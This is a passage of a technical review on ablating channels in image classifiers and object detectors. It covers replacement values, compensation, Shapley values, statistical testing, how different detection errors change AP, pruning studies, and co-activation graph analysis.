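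To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f_{c \leftarrow a}(x),\, f(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $f_{c \leftarrow a}(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$ with component $c$ held at $a$, and the loss $L$ measures how far that output is from the intact network's output $f(x)$. The search for $a^*$ starts from the mean and adjusts it step by step, as training adjusts weights.

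No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. Resampling averages the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. For a convolutional channel, this guarantee requires $a^*$ to be a whole map with its own value at each position, because a single number repeated across the map could do worse than a resampled map.

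| Replacement | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no data, and is a normal value for channels that are often silent | Removes any constant level that later layers depend on |
| Mean | Keeps the channel's average level | May be a value that the channel never produces |
| Resample | Uses only real activation maps | Inserts another image's content, and varies from draw to draw |
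| Optimal | Does the least damage of any fixed value | Needs a separate fit for each channel, and can still mislead later layers |

The best replacement value can differ between channels. A channel that outputs 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1. If the next layer responds to any value above 0.5, mean ablation triggers that response on every image, while zero ablation leaves the channel's output unchanged on most images. For a channel that always outputs about 10, zero ablation is more disruptive than mean ablation.

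Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2, which had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. They attribute the extra loss from the other three methods to spoofing.

Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss by construction, so a lower loss doesn't by itself prove that its ranking is better. Li and Janson therefore also compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful replacement, in which each component took its value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The equivalent for a detector would be the same photograph with one object exchanged, which researchers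 rarely have.

These components were attention heads and whole sublayers of a language model, far larger than a single channel, so the percentages may be very different in a convolutional detector. The fit also requires a smooth loss, so the fitted constant may not be the one that best preserves mAP.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can hide the effect of an ablation even with a good replacement value. Suppose that channel A outputs 1 when the target is present and 0 otherwise. A later channel B computes $\text{ReLU}(t - A)$, where $t$ is another signal with the same values as A in the intact network. The detector's score is $A + B$. In the intact network, $t$ and $A$ cancel, so B is always 0. Setting A to zero raises B to 1 on images with the target, so the score doesn't change. A's ablation importance is therefore zero, although A supplied the entire score in the intact network.

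B becomes active only because A is missing, without any change to the weights, whereas in ordinary redundancy the second channel is already active before the ablation. A co-activation graph of the intact network does not show B's role, because B's output never varies there. To measure A's direct effect, the experimenter can ablate A while holding B at its intact value of 0. The score then falls to 0.

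The well-known demonstrations of compensation come from language models, where ablating one attention head can lead later heads to contribute more to the same answer. They do not establish that convolutional networks do the same. In *Neuron Shapley*, a face classifier trained with filter dropout, which randomly switches filters off during training, withstood the loss of its most important filters better than one trained without it. The paper suggests that dropout encourages redundancy. Compensation could also be involved, but accuracy alone can't show whether later channels changed their activity. A test for compensation in a detector would have to record those channels before and after the ablation.

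### Retraining after removal

Pruning researchers usually retrain a network after removing channels, which often restores much of the lost accuracy. In the 2016 experiments, one pruned version of VGG-16 had the correct class among its five highest-scoring classes for 77.8% of ImageNet images (its top-5 accuracy). After five more rounds of training, this rose to 84.5%, compared with 89.3% for the intact network.

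Ablating a channel without retraining measures how much the existing network depends on it. Retraining the network after the ablation shows whether the remaining channels can learn to compensate. They may do so easily even if the channel was essential to the original network. Retraining may also change what the remaining channels detect.

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the loss immediately after removal predicts accuracy after retraining. They removed many random sets of filters, retrained each pruned network, and used the Kendall correlation to compare the networks' ranking by loss before retraining with their ranking by accuracy afterward. To calculate this correlation, subtract the number of pairs of networks in opposite orders in the two rankings from the number in the same order, then divide by the total number of pairs. The correlation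 would be −1 if a lower loss always led to higher final accuracy.

It was 0.02 for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For VGG-19, 71.2% of the sampled sets ended up with higher accuracy than the set with the lowest loss after removal.

These experiments typically removed half of the filters in each layer, so they provide little evidence about single channels. In a toy digit classifier with ten filters per layer, removing two filters from one layer gave correlations between −0.60 and −0.76 between the immediate loss and the final accuracy. Removing half of the filters in all three convolutional layers weakened the correlation to −0.14. The immediate loss was therefore a fair guide to the final accuracy when the removal was small and the network simple. Feng and colleagues note that measuring loss on removal remains useful for pruning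 methods that involve no retraining.

### Removing many channels

In cumulative ablation, the experimenter ranks the channels, removes them one by one without restoring any, and plots accuracy against the number removed. Removing the lowest-ranked channels first tests whether they are dispensable. If two channels duplicate each other, accuracy falls only when the second one is removed, so whichever channel is removed second appears important and the other does not.

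Rankings also become outdated as the network shrinks. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 in 2019 without retraining it, rankings computed only once did clearly worse than rankings recomputed after each step.

In the 2016 bird classifier, removing some channels individually lowered the loss. Even so, accuracy held up better when the team started with the channels whose removal changed the loss least in either direction than when it started with those whose removal lowered it. Several removals that were harmless or helpful alone could destabilise the network together.

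Shapley values avoid this dependence on a single order of removal. *Neuron Shapley* estimates them from sampled orders, replacing removed filters with their mean output. To reduce computation, the algorithm stops removing filters once accuracy falls below a set threshold, because further removals change little. It also takes new samples only for filters whose place in or out of the top 100 is still uncertain. In a face classifier with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000.

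The main test used Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. For four classes, including "zebra" and "dumbbell", removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those with the largest single-ablation drops.

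This is good evidence that Shapley values identify groups of filters the classifier depends on, but weaker evidence about each filter, because the test removed them together. Shapley values also average in effects measured after many other filters had been removed, when a filter's role may differ from its role in the intact network.

Shapley values can also be negative. In a classifier that predicts gender from faces, removing filters with the most negative Shapley values, computed for accuracy on a balanced set of faces, raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

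Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, turn the usual question around. Instead of asking how well the network performs with certain units removed, they ask which units are likely to be intact given that it performs well. A mask $m$ lists which units are intact (1) and which are set to zero (0). If every mask is equally likely at the start and $p(m)$ is the accuracy with mask $m$, the probability of a mask given success is

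$$P(m \mid \text{success}) \propto \frac{p(m)}{1 - p(m)}.$$

A mask with 95% accuracy therefore gets 19 times the weight of a mask with 50%. The importance of unit $i$ is $1 - H_i$, where $H_i$ is the entropy, in bits, of whether the unit is intact in the weighted masks. A unit that makes no difference is intact in half of the weighted masks, so its importance is 0. A unit that is intact with probability 0.95 has an importance of about 0.71. A unit with a probability of 0.05 has the same importance, but it interferes with the task, so the probability has to be reported with the score.

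The test network was a small feed-forward model rather than a convolutional one. It predicts the properties of 350 animals, and Nam and colleagues ablated a layer of 24 units. Many units with high activation had low importance, which supports the distinction between activity and effect. But even 24 units can be masked in almost 17 million ways, and the exact calculation for 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. A learned approximation needed about 1% of that computation. The team leaves use of the approximation on larger networks to future work.

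### Sampling error

A small drop in accuracy may be due to chance in the choice of test images. Suppose a yes/no detector classifies 4,000 of 5,000 images correctly before an ablation and 3,970 after it, a drop of 0.6 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of images, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about −1.0 to 2.2 points, so the ablation might have had no effect.

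However, both versions of the detector process the same images, so the experimenter can compare them image by image. If the ablation spoiled 50 correct answers and corrected 20 wrong ones, the other 4,930 images add nothing to the difference. With the same two accuracies, the interval then narrows to about 0.3 to 0.9 points, which excludes zero.

mAP is not an average of separate image scores, so this calculation doesn't apply to it. The bootstrap does. The experimenter stores both networks' boxes for every image, draws 5,000 images at random with replacement, and computes both mAPs on that draw. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 differences, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate confidence interval. Each draw must use the same images for both networks, and it should select whole images because boxes in one image are not independent. If the images are frames from videos, it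 should select whole videos. None of this requires running the networks again.

Testing many channels also produces false positives. If 1,000 channels have no effect, a test with a 5% error rate will flag about 50 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00005. The channel in the example has a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the ablation had no real effect) of about 0.0005, so its effect would no longer count as significant.

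The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the flagged channels below a limit such as 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05 \times k / 1000$. If 20 channels have p-values of 0.0005 or less, the threshold for the 20th is 0.001, and all 20 pass.

Even after correction, the channels at the top of a ranking tend to have inflated scores, because chance helped to put them there. Choosing the channels on one set of images and measuring their drops on another avoids this. *Neuron Shapley* split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in half, using one half for validation and the other for testing.

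This kind of confidence interval accounts only for variation from the choice of images. Resample ablation adds variation from the choice of replacement maps, but averaging over several draws can reduce it. Switching from zero to mean ablation can move a channel's score far outside its interval, and retraining the network from different starting weights produces a different set of channels.

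## Removing channels from object detectors

A detector can lose mAP because it misses objects, gives them the wrong class, places their boxes badly or ranks its boxes in a different order. Ablation importance combines these errors in one number.

### How different errors change AP

Take a test set with four trucks. The intact detector returns four "truck" boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right. It never finds the fourth truck. Interpolated precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, so

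$$AP = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.6875.$$

Suppose that ablating one channel removes the second box and adds a false box at the end of the list. The boxes are now correct, false, correct and false. Interpolated precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.25 and 2/3 from there to a recall of 0.5, which gives an AP of 0.417. The new false box does not lower the AP because it ranks below every correct box.

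Ablating another channel leaves the same four boxes but moves the wrong one to the top. Precision peaks at 0.75, when the detector finds the third truck, and interpolation applies that value to all lower recalls. AP therefore falls by 0.125 to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, although the detector still finds the same three trucks.

Other errors have different costs:

| Effect of the ablation | "Truck" boxes in order of confidence | AP for trucks |
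|---|---|---|
| None (intact detector) | right, right, wrong, right | 0.6875 |
| Misses the second truck and adds a false box | right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.417 |
| Labels the second truck "bus" | right, wrong, right | 0.417 |
| Places the second truck's box badly | right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.375 |
| Ranks the wrong box first | wrong, right, right, right | 0.5625 |
| Keeps a duplicate box on the second truck | right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.65 |
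| Drops the false box | right, right, right | 0.75 |

A badly placed box lowers AP more than a missing one, because the detector misses the truck and also adds a false positive. Labeling the truck a bus lowers truck AP as much as missing it does, but it also adds a false positive to the bus detections. In the last row, AP rises, so the channel's importance is negative.

A single channel can cause any of these errors. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes each YOLOv3 detection as a vector of 85 numbers: four coordinates, one score for whether there is an object, and 80 class probabilities. The detector computes all of them from the same final feature maps. Changes in the scores or positions can also affect which duplicates non-maximum suppression removes.

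### Separating the errors

AP for each class shows which classes an ablation harms or helps. If an ablation lowers AP by 0.10 for trucks and raises it by 0.10 for buses, the two changes cancel out in mAP.

Comparing AP at several IoU thresholds helps identify errors in box position. Suppose each of the three correct truck boxes has an IoU of 0.8 with its truck, and an ablation reduces this to 0.7 without changing the ranking. AP at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.6875, but the boxes now pass only five of COCO's ten thresholds instead of seven, so the average over all ten falls from 0.481 to 0.344. If the detector needs a channel to detect trucks at all, ablating it lowers AP at the loose thresholds too.

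TIDE, a toolbox for analysing detection errors, sorts them into six types. Theodoridis, Maucher and Schilling (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, list its rules, which by default use IoU thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5:

| Error type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification | Good overlap with an object, but the wrong class |
| Localisation | Right class, but an IoU below 0.5 |
| Both | Wrong class and an IoU below 0.5 |
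| Duplicate | Right class and good overlap, but another box already has the object |
| Background | An IoU below 0.1 with any object |
| Missed | No box for the object |

TIDE corrects one type of error at a time and measures how much mAP would rise. For the intact truck detector, deleting the false box raises AP by 0.0625, and leaving the missed truck out of the count raises it by 0.229. Older tools kept each correction in place while making the next. If they had corrected the missed truck first, deleting the false box would have raised AP by 0.083. Theodoridis and colleagues warn that correcting errors in sequence greatly overestimates the effect of whichever error comes last.

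An experimenter can run TIDE before and after an ablation, but the totals don't show whether the errors involve the same objects both times. Theodoridis and colleagues propose a method that shows this. It matches each detector's boxes to the real objects as mAP does, then sorts the objects into four sets: those found by both detectors, only by the first, only by the second, and by neither. It also labels each missed object with the type of error that would have to be corrected to recover it.

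In the first truck ablation, both versions detect two trucks, only the intact version detects a third, and neither detects the fourth. In the ablation that only reorders the boxes, both versions detect the same three trucks, so the comparison shows no difference, although AP fell by 0.125. The method starts from the real objects and so leaves out false positives, a limitation that Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge. When AP falls but the four sets stay the same, the ranking and the false boxes are the places to look for the cause.

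Theodoridis and colleagues compared two detectors with different backbones, and one detector on clean and noisy images. The detector with the slightly lower mAP found some objects that the other missed. More surprisingly, a detector found some objects in noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones. The study did not test ablated networks, but an ablation may have similar effects, so it makes sense to count the objects gained as well as those lost.

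### Filters in early detectors

R-CNN, a detector from 2013 and 2014, ran a convolutional network on each proposed region of an image and passed the resulting features to a separate linear classifier for each class. This made it easy to train and test a new classifier on a subset of the filters.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, did this with the 256 filters of the network's fifth and last convolutional layer. They reduced each map to its maximum, trained a classifier for each of 20 classes, and ranked the filters by the size of their weights in that classifier. They then trained new classifiers on the highest-ranked filters only. These are some of their results for the network fine-tuned for detection:

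| Class | Filters needed for 50% of full AP | Filters needed for 90% of full AP |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 30 |
| Boat | 15 | 80 |
| Bird | 20 | 80 |

Most classes needed 30 to 40 filters to reach 90%. The counts are approximate because Agrawal and colleagues tried only 17 subset sizes, with none between 50 and 80. The 50 most useful filters for one class overlapped little with those for another, although related classes shared more.

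These figures show how many filters are enough for a new classifier, not how much worse the original detector would perform without them. Ten filters are enough to recognise people fairly well, but a different ten might do almost as well. The experiment classified regions that annotators had already outlined, so it did not test whether the detector could find objects or place boxes around them.

In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the position of a response matters. Replacing each map in the fifth layer with its maximum lowered mAP from 47.6% to 25.4% for detection, but only from 65.6% to 62.5% for whole-image classification. Keeping the positions but reducing every value to 0 or 1 lowered detection mAP by less than two points. Position therefore mattered much more for detection than for classification, and results from classifiers may underestimate its importance.

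Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied a similar network fine-tuned for detection. They found that an average of nine filters were largely responsible for recognising each class. People judged that 40% of these filters responded to a nameable object part, such as a wheel or a leg, compared with 7% of all filters.

Removing features could even improve R-CNN. *Do More Dropouts in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection* (2014) removed features from the last convolutional layer separately for each class and reported an mAP of 56.4% on PASCAL VOC 2010, compared with 53.7% for R-CNN. But the paper also trained a new classifier on a merged set of features, so the removal may not explain the whole gain.

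### Switching off channels in YOLO detectors

Few if any published studies seem to remove one channel at a time from a current convolutional detector and report the change in mAP. Researchers more often estimate a channel's effect from gradients, as in the visualisation paper *YOLO* (2022).

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle to testing a detector's channels one at a time. Lan, Choi and Tian (2025), in *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis*, timed YOLOX-S, a small detector, at 18.1 milliseconds per image on an older graphics card. At that speed, testing 1,000 channels one at a time on the 5,000 images of COCO's validation set would take about 25 hours.

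The closest experiment is by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They studied YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 detectors trained on COCO, along with two networks that label every pixel of an image. They started from the class score of one predicted box and distributed it backwards through the network, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ adds to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all such amounts, the relevance that passes from $j$ to $i$ is

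$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

If two units add 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. Summing the relevance over every position in a channel's map gives the channel's contribution to that box.

Dreyer and colleagues then set the channels in a layer to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured the change in the box's class logit (the class score before it is converted to a probability). They did this without retraining, in several layers and for 100 random predictions, and summarised the size of the change in one number. For YOLOv5, this number was 2.39 with the best relevance method and 1.43 when they ordered the channels by average activation. For YOLOv6, the figures were 1.45 and 1.00.

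This is direct evidence from detectors that the most active channels are not necessarily the most influential. In a photograph with several objects, for example, a channel that responds to a rider can be very active without affecting the score of the box around the horse. The advantage over average activation was smaller in the reverse test, which began with every channel in a layer set to zero and restored the most relevant first. For YOLOv6, the method that had been best at removal scored 1.37, and average activation scored 1.35.

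The relevance scores also suggest that detectors spread their evidence over many channels. Depending on the variant of the method, 18% to 23% of the channels accounted for 80% of the relevance in YOLOv6, compared with 35% to 53% in YOLOv5. In a layer of 512 channels, 18% is about 92 channels, so ablating just one of them may have little effect.

Some of the influential channels responded to things outside the bounding box. Frisbee detections in YOLOv6 depended partly on channels for dog features, because dogs often appear in photographs with frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues edited the dog out of one image, the detector missed the frisbee. When they instead switched off the dog channels, the frisbee logit fell by about 6% in images with a dog and did not change significantly in images without one.

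Switching off person channels affected surfboard detection more than switching off surfboard channels affected person detection. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. In some images, switching off three background channels was enough to make YOLOv6 miss the surfboard.

These results do not translate directly into ablation importance. If a frisbee's logit is 2, a 6% drop lowers its probability only from 0.88 to 0.87, and AP stays the same unless another box now ranks above it. Dreyer and colleagues also chose the order of removal separately for each prediction and removed channels cumulatively, whereas ablation importance is computed for one channel at a time over a whole dataset.

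### Components of detection transformers

Detection transformers combine a convolutional backbone with a transformer, which uses attention to exchange information between positions in the image. The transformer's encoder refines the image features, and its decoder turns learned vectors, called query embeddings, into boxes. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) damaged three such detectors (DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO) and tested them on COCO without retraining.

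One study randomly set 5% to 50% of the weights in one type of component to zero, using 100 random selections at each level. The components were the query embeddings and the attention layers in the encoder and decoder. The study did not ablate any convolutional channels and left the backbone intact.

Instead of mAP, Hütten and colleagues used two scores. For classification they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For box position they used generalised IoU. If $C$ is the area of the smallest box that encloses both the predicted and the real box, and $U$ is the area the two cover together, then

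$$\text{gIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{C - U}{C}.$$

Unlike IoU, generalised IoU is still higher for near misses than for distant ones when the boxes don't overlap. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 200 pixels, have an IoU of 0 and a generalised IoU of −0.33. With a shift of 400 pixels, the IoU is still 0, but the generalised IoU falls to −0.6.

In DETR, zeroing half of the encoder's attention weights lowered the position score by 39 percentage points and the classification score by 29. The same damage to the layers through which the decoder reads the image features lowered the position score by 26 points, but the classification score stayed stable until the highest level of damage. Removing half of the query embeddings' values lowered the position score by 9 points and the classification score by about 5. Damage to the attention among the queries had little effect on position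 and slightly improved classification.

A single mAP figure would not have shown these differences. However, Hütten and colleagues excluded unmatched boxes when they calculated the classification score, so it can rise even if the detector as a whole gets worse.

The newer detectors tolerated damage better. Removing 30% of the attention weights in any one of DINO's blocks had almost no effect. Setting all of its learned content queries to zero raised the classification score by 1.15 points and left the position score nearly unchanged. Hütten and colleagues then retrained DINO with these queries fixed at zero. It scored 81.1% for position and 86.9% for classification, compared with 81.6% and 85.5% for a version trained with the queries. Ablation had correctly indicated that the detector could do without the queries, though they did seem to help early in training.

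### Evidence from pruning

Pruning studies remove many more channels from convolutional detectors, but most retrain the network afterwards, so they provide only indirect evidence about the original channels.

Lan and colleagues pruned channels from four convolutional detectors and retrained all of them. Before pruning, they trained each detector with an additional objective that concentrates useful information in fewer channels. They then scored the channels by combining activations with gradients, giving more weight to positions inside or near real objects. On COCO, the mAP results, in percent, were:

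| Detector | Original | Unpruned, with the additional objective | Lightly pruned | Most heavily pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 39.4 | 40.2 | 39.5 (15% less computation) | 38.7 (25% less) |
| GFL | 40.2 | 40.5 | 39.8 (15% less) | 39.4 (25% less) |
| YOLOF | 37.5 | 39.0 | 38.1 (20% less) | 37.1 (40% less) |

Lightly pruned versions of ATSS and YOLOF scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than unpruned detectors trained in the same way. They scored higher than the original detectors, but those were trained without the benefit of the additional objective.

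On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with fewer classes, detectors could lose a much larger share of their parameters. GFL with 70% fewer parameters reached 90.4%, about the same as the unpruned version trained with the additional objective (90.3%). YOLOX-S with 75% fewer parameters reached 89.6%, compared with 92.3%. How many channels a detector can lose therefore depends on the task as well as the network. These figures may overstate how many channels an ordinary detector could lose, because the additional objective is designed to move information into fewer channels.

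Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, did not retrain their detectors, but they removed whole convolutional layers instead of single channels. They ranked the layers in two ways, by the total size of their weights and by the product of activations and gradients, and set the weights of the lowest 5% to zero. On COCO, they obtained these mAP values:

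| Network | Intact | Ranked by weight size | Ranked by activation and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.148 |
| RetinaNet | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Shukla and Tapas argue that the ranking based on activations and gradients gives better trade-offs between accuracy and speed. But the simpler ranking by weight size gave higher accuracy in four of the five networks. The differences are tiny, and the results include no confidence intervals. The intact detectors were also weak, with an mAP of about 0.15, compared with 0.375 to 0.402 for the original detectors that Lan and colleagues tested on COCO.

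Removing the lowest-ranked layers changed no mAP value by more than 0.005. Many single channels in those layers probably have effects too small to detect in a test of this size, unless the effects of different channels cancelled each other out.

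## Building and reading a co-activation graph

To build a co-activation graph, an experimenter only records the network's activations, so the graph can include channels whose ablation has no measurable effect.

### From activations to edges

Horta and colleagues built graphs for three image classifiers. Two were small networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The third was MobileNetV2, a much deeper network that classified 94.43% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In each graph, they connected channels within and across layers, and channels to output classes, only if their Spearman correlation was above 0.3.

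A class node represents the network's score for that class, not the true label. An edge between a channel and "truck" therefore means the channel tends to be more active on images with a high truck score, including images whose true label is something else.

The MobileNetV2 graph has 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, so about 2.3% of the 8,046,066 possible pairs passed the threshold. A node has 92 neighbours on average, which is too many to interpret by eye, so Horta and colleagues summarised the graph with centrality scores and communities.

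### Degree and PageRank

A graph with five nodes shows how these summaries work. Suppose channel W responds to wheels, channel F responds to fur, and nobody knows what channel U responds to. The other two nodes are the classes "truck" and "dog". Five correlations pass the threshold: W–U (0.6), W–truck (0.7), U–truck (0.5), U–F (0.4) and F–dog (0.8).

The weighted degree of node $i$ is the sum of its edge weights, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$:

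$$D_i = \sum_j A_{ij}.$$

PageRank also takes into account how central a node's neighbours are. With $N$ nodes in the graph, it is

$$PR_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{D_j}\,PR_j.$$

PageRank models a person walking from node to node. With probability $d$, usually 0.85, they follow an edge, choosing heavier edges more often. Otherwise they jump to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of time they spend there. To calculate it, researchers give every node the same starting value and apply the PageRank formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

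| Node | Weighted degree | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.5 | 0.239 |
| W | 1.3 | 0.207 |
| F | 1.2 | 0.212 |
| truck | 1.2 | 0.192 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.150 |

F has a lower degree than W but a higher PageRank. The only edge from "dog" leads to F, so a random walk that leaves "dog" along an edge always goes to F. Without the random jumps, PageRank in a graph like this would be proportional to weighted degree, so the two scores often rank nodes similarly.

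A channel has high centrality when its activity resembles that of many other nodes, whether or not later layers use it. In the four-channel detector, the unused channel C was as central as A and B. The next section covers an experiment in which Horta and colleagues removed channels in order of centrality and measured the effect on accuracy.

### Communities

To find communities, Horta and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division of the nodes with high modularity. Modularity compares the edge weight inside the communities with the weight expected if the same nodes, with the same degrees, had random connections. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as

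$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{D_i D_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where $m$ is the total edge weight and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise.

In the five-node graph, the total weight is 3.0. Dividing the nodes into {W, U, truck} and {F, dog} leaves only the U–F edge between communities, so 86.7% of the weight is inside them. Random connections would put 55.6% inside, and the difference is the modularity, 0.311. Putting all five nodes in one community gives a modularity of 0.

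The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community. It moves one node at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity most, until no move raises it further. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.

Horta and colleagues found three communities in the MobileNetV2 graph. As a control, Horta (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, repeated the analysis on an untrained MobileNetV2 with random weights. The classes fell into these groups:

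| Network | Classes in each community | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, trained | deer, dog, horse / frog, bird, cat / airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |
| MobileNetV2, untrained | airplane, cat, dog, ship / automobile, bird / deer, frog, horse, truck | 0.22 |
| Clothing classifier | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt / trouser, dress / sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | above 0.4 |
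| Digit classifier | 0, 2, 4, 6 / 5, 7, 8, 9 / 1, 3 | above 0.4 |

The control is good evidence that training produced the division between animals and vehicles. It also shows that a graph can have some community structure before the network has learned anything, so positive modularity alone doesn't show that a grouping is meaningful. The digit groups, for example, have no obvious meaning despite their higher modularity.

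When Horta and colleagues raised the algorithm's resolution setting from 1.0 to 1.2, the two animal communities merged. (In many other programs, a higher resolution produces smaller communities.) They report a modularity of 0.489 both before and after the merger, so modularity can't be used to choose between three communities and two.

These results are about classes. Horta and colleagues consider it plausible that channels for animal parts belong to the animal communities and channels for vehicle parts to the vehicle community, but they did not test this. A channel in the vehicle community might respond to wheels, or to the road or sky behind the vehicle.

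Later work also focused on classes. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (2023), Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues built graphs for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and extracted a hierarchy of classes from each. They first converted the class nodes into vectors and compared the vectors' similarity with the distances between classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 for ImageNet and 0.09 to 0.36 for CIFAR-100.

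A single community label can also hide a channel's links to other groups. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* measures these links with the participation coefficient,

$$p_i = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{D_{ic}}{D_i}\right)^2,$$

where $D_{ic}$ is the total weight of node $i$'s edges to community $c$. All of W's edges stay within its community, so its coefficient is 0. U has a weight of 1.1 inside its community and 0.4 outside it, so its coefficient is 0.39.

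### Explaining one channel

To explain U, a researcher would start with its neighbours. Its strongest edges lead to a wheel channel and the class "truck", and it belongs to their community, so it probably responds to vehicles or to something that often appears with them. The weaker edge to the fur channel might come from photographs of dogs in cars. The researcher could check these guesses by looking at the images and positions where U is most active.

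This works only because someone has already identified W and F. If no hidden channel in a network has a label, the class nodes are the only starting point. They may not help much with channels in early layers, which often respond to edges and textures found in many classes.

Horta tested the edges between classes and neurons in the digit and clothing classifiers. For each class, he selected the most strongly correlated neurons in the first fully connected layer after the convolutions and activated them artificially. Activating the top seven was enough to make the clothing classifier predict the intended class for all ten classes. The digit classifier did so 80% of the time. The neurons linked to a class could therefore produce its prediction as a group, but the test did not involve convolutional channels or measure each neuron's contribution.

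Channels connected to two classes may help explain why the network confuses them. For each pair of classes, Horta measured the share of neighbours they had in common and counted how many times the network mistook one class for the other. The Spearman correlation between these two measures was 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothing. Shared neighbours could cause these mistakes, but they could also reflect how similar the images are.

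The graph covers all recorded layers at once and needs only one pass through the test images, whereas ablating every pair of the 4,002 hidden nodes in the MobileNetV2 graph would take about eight million passes. Channels joined by strong edges might be redundant, so the graph can help narrow down which ones are worth ablating together.

### Explaining mistakes in words

In *Generating Local Textual Explanations for CNNs* (2021), Horta and Mileo extended the graph to produce written explanations of why a classifier put an image in the wrong class. Horta describes the method in detail in his thesis. He tested it on a VGG-16 network that identified 200 species of birds with 86% accuracy.

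The extended graph has nodes for images and for attributes such as "brown primary colour". An edge joins an image to each channel that was unusually active on it, and other edges join training images to the attributes that people had recorded for them. When the classifier makes a mistake, the method considers every attribute that differs between the correct species and the predicted one. It then estimates which of the two values the image is closer to in the graph, using a score for image $i$ and attribute value $a$:

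$$\text{Link}(i,a) = \frac{\text{PersonalisedPageRank}(i,a)}{\text{PageRank}(a)}.$$

Personalised PageRank uses the same kind of random walk, but each jump returns to the image in question. Dividing its scores by those from ordinary PageRank keeps common attributes from always ranking highest, which matters because the dataset had 1,443 birds with brown as their primary colour and only 27 with pink.

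In one example, the classifier mistook a black-footed albatross for a blue jay. The method linked the image to a blue primary colour, blue upperparts and white underparts, all of which fit the blue jay. It linked the bill and nape to values that fit the albatross, so it ruled them out as causes of the error. The resulting explanation was that the network had identified the primary colour as blue instead of brown, with similar statements for the upperparts and underparts.

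When the method chose between two values, it was right 77.4% to 83.4% of the time on average, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing. It distinguished pink from white underparts in 99% of cases, but purple from pink in only 45%.

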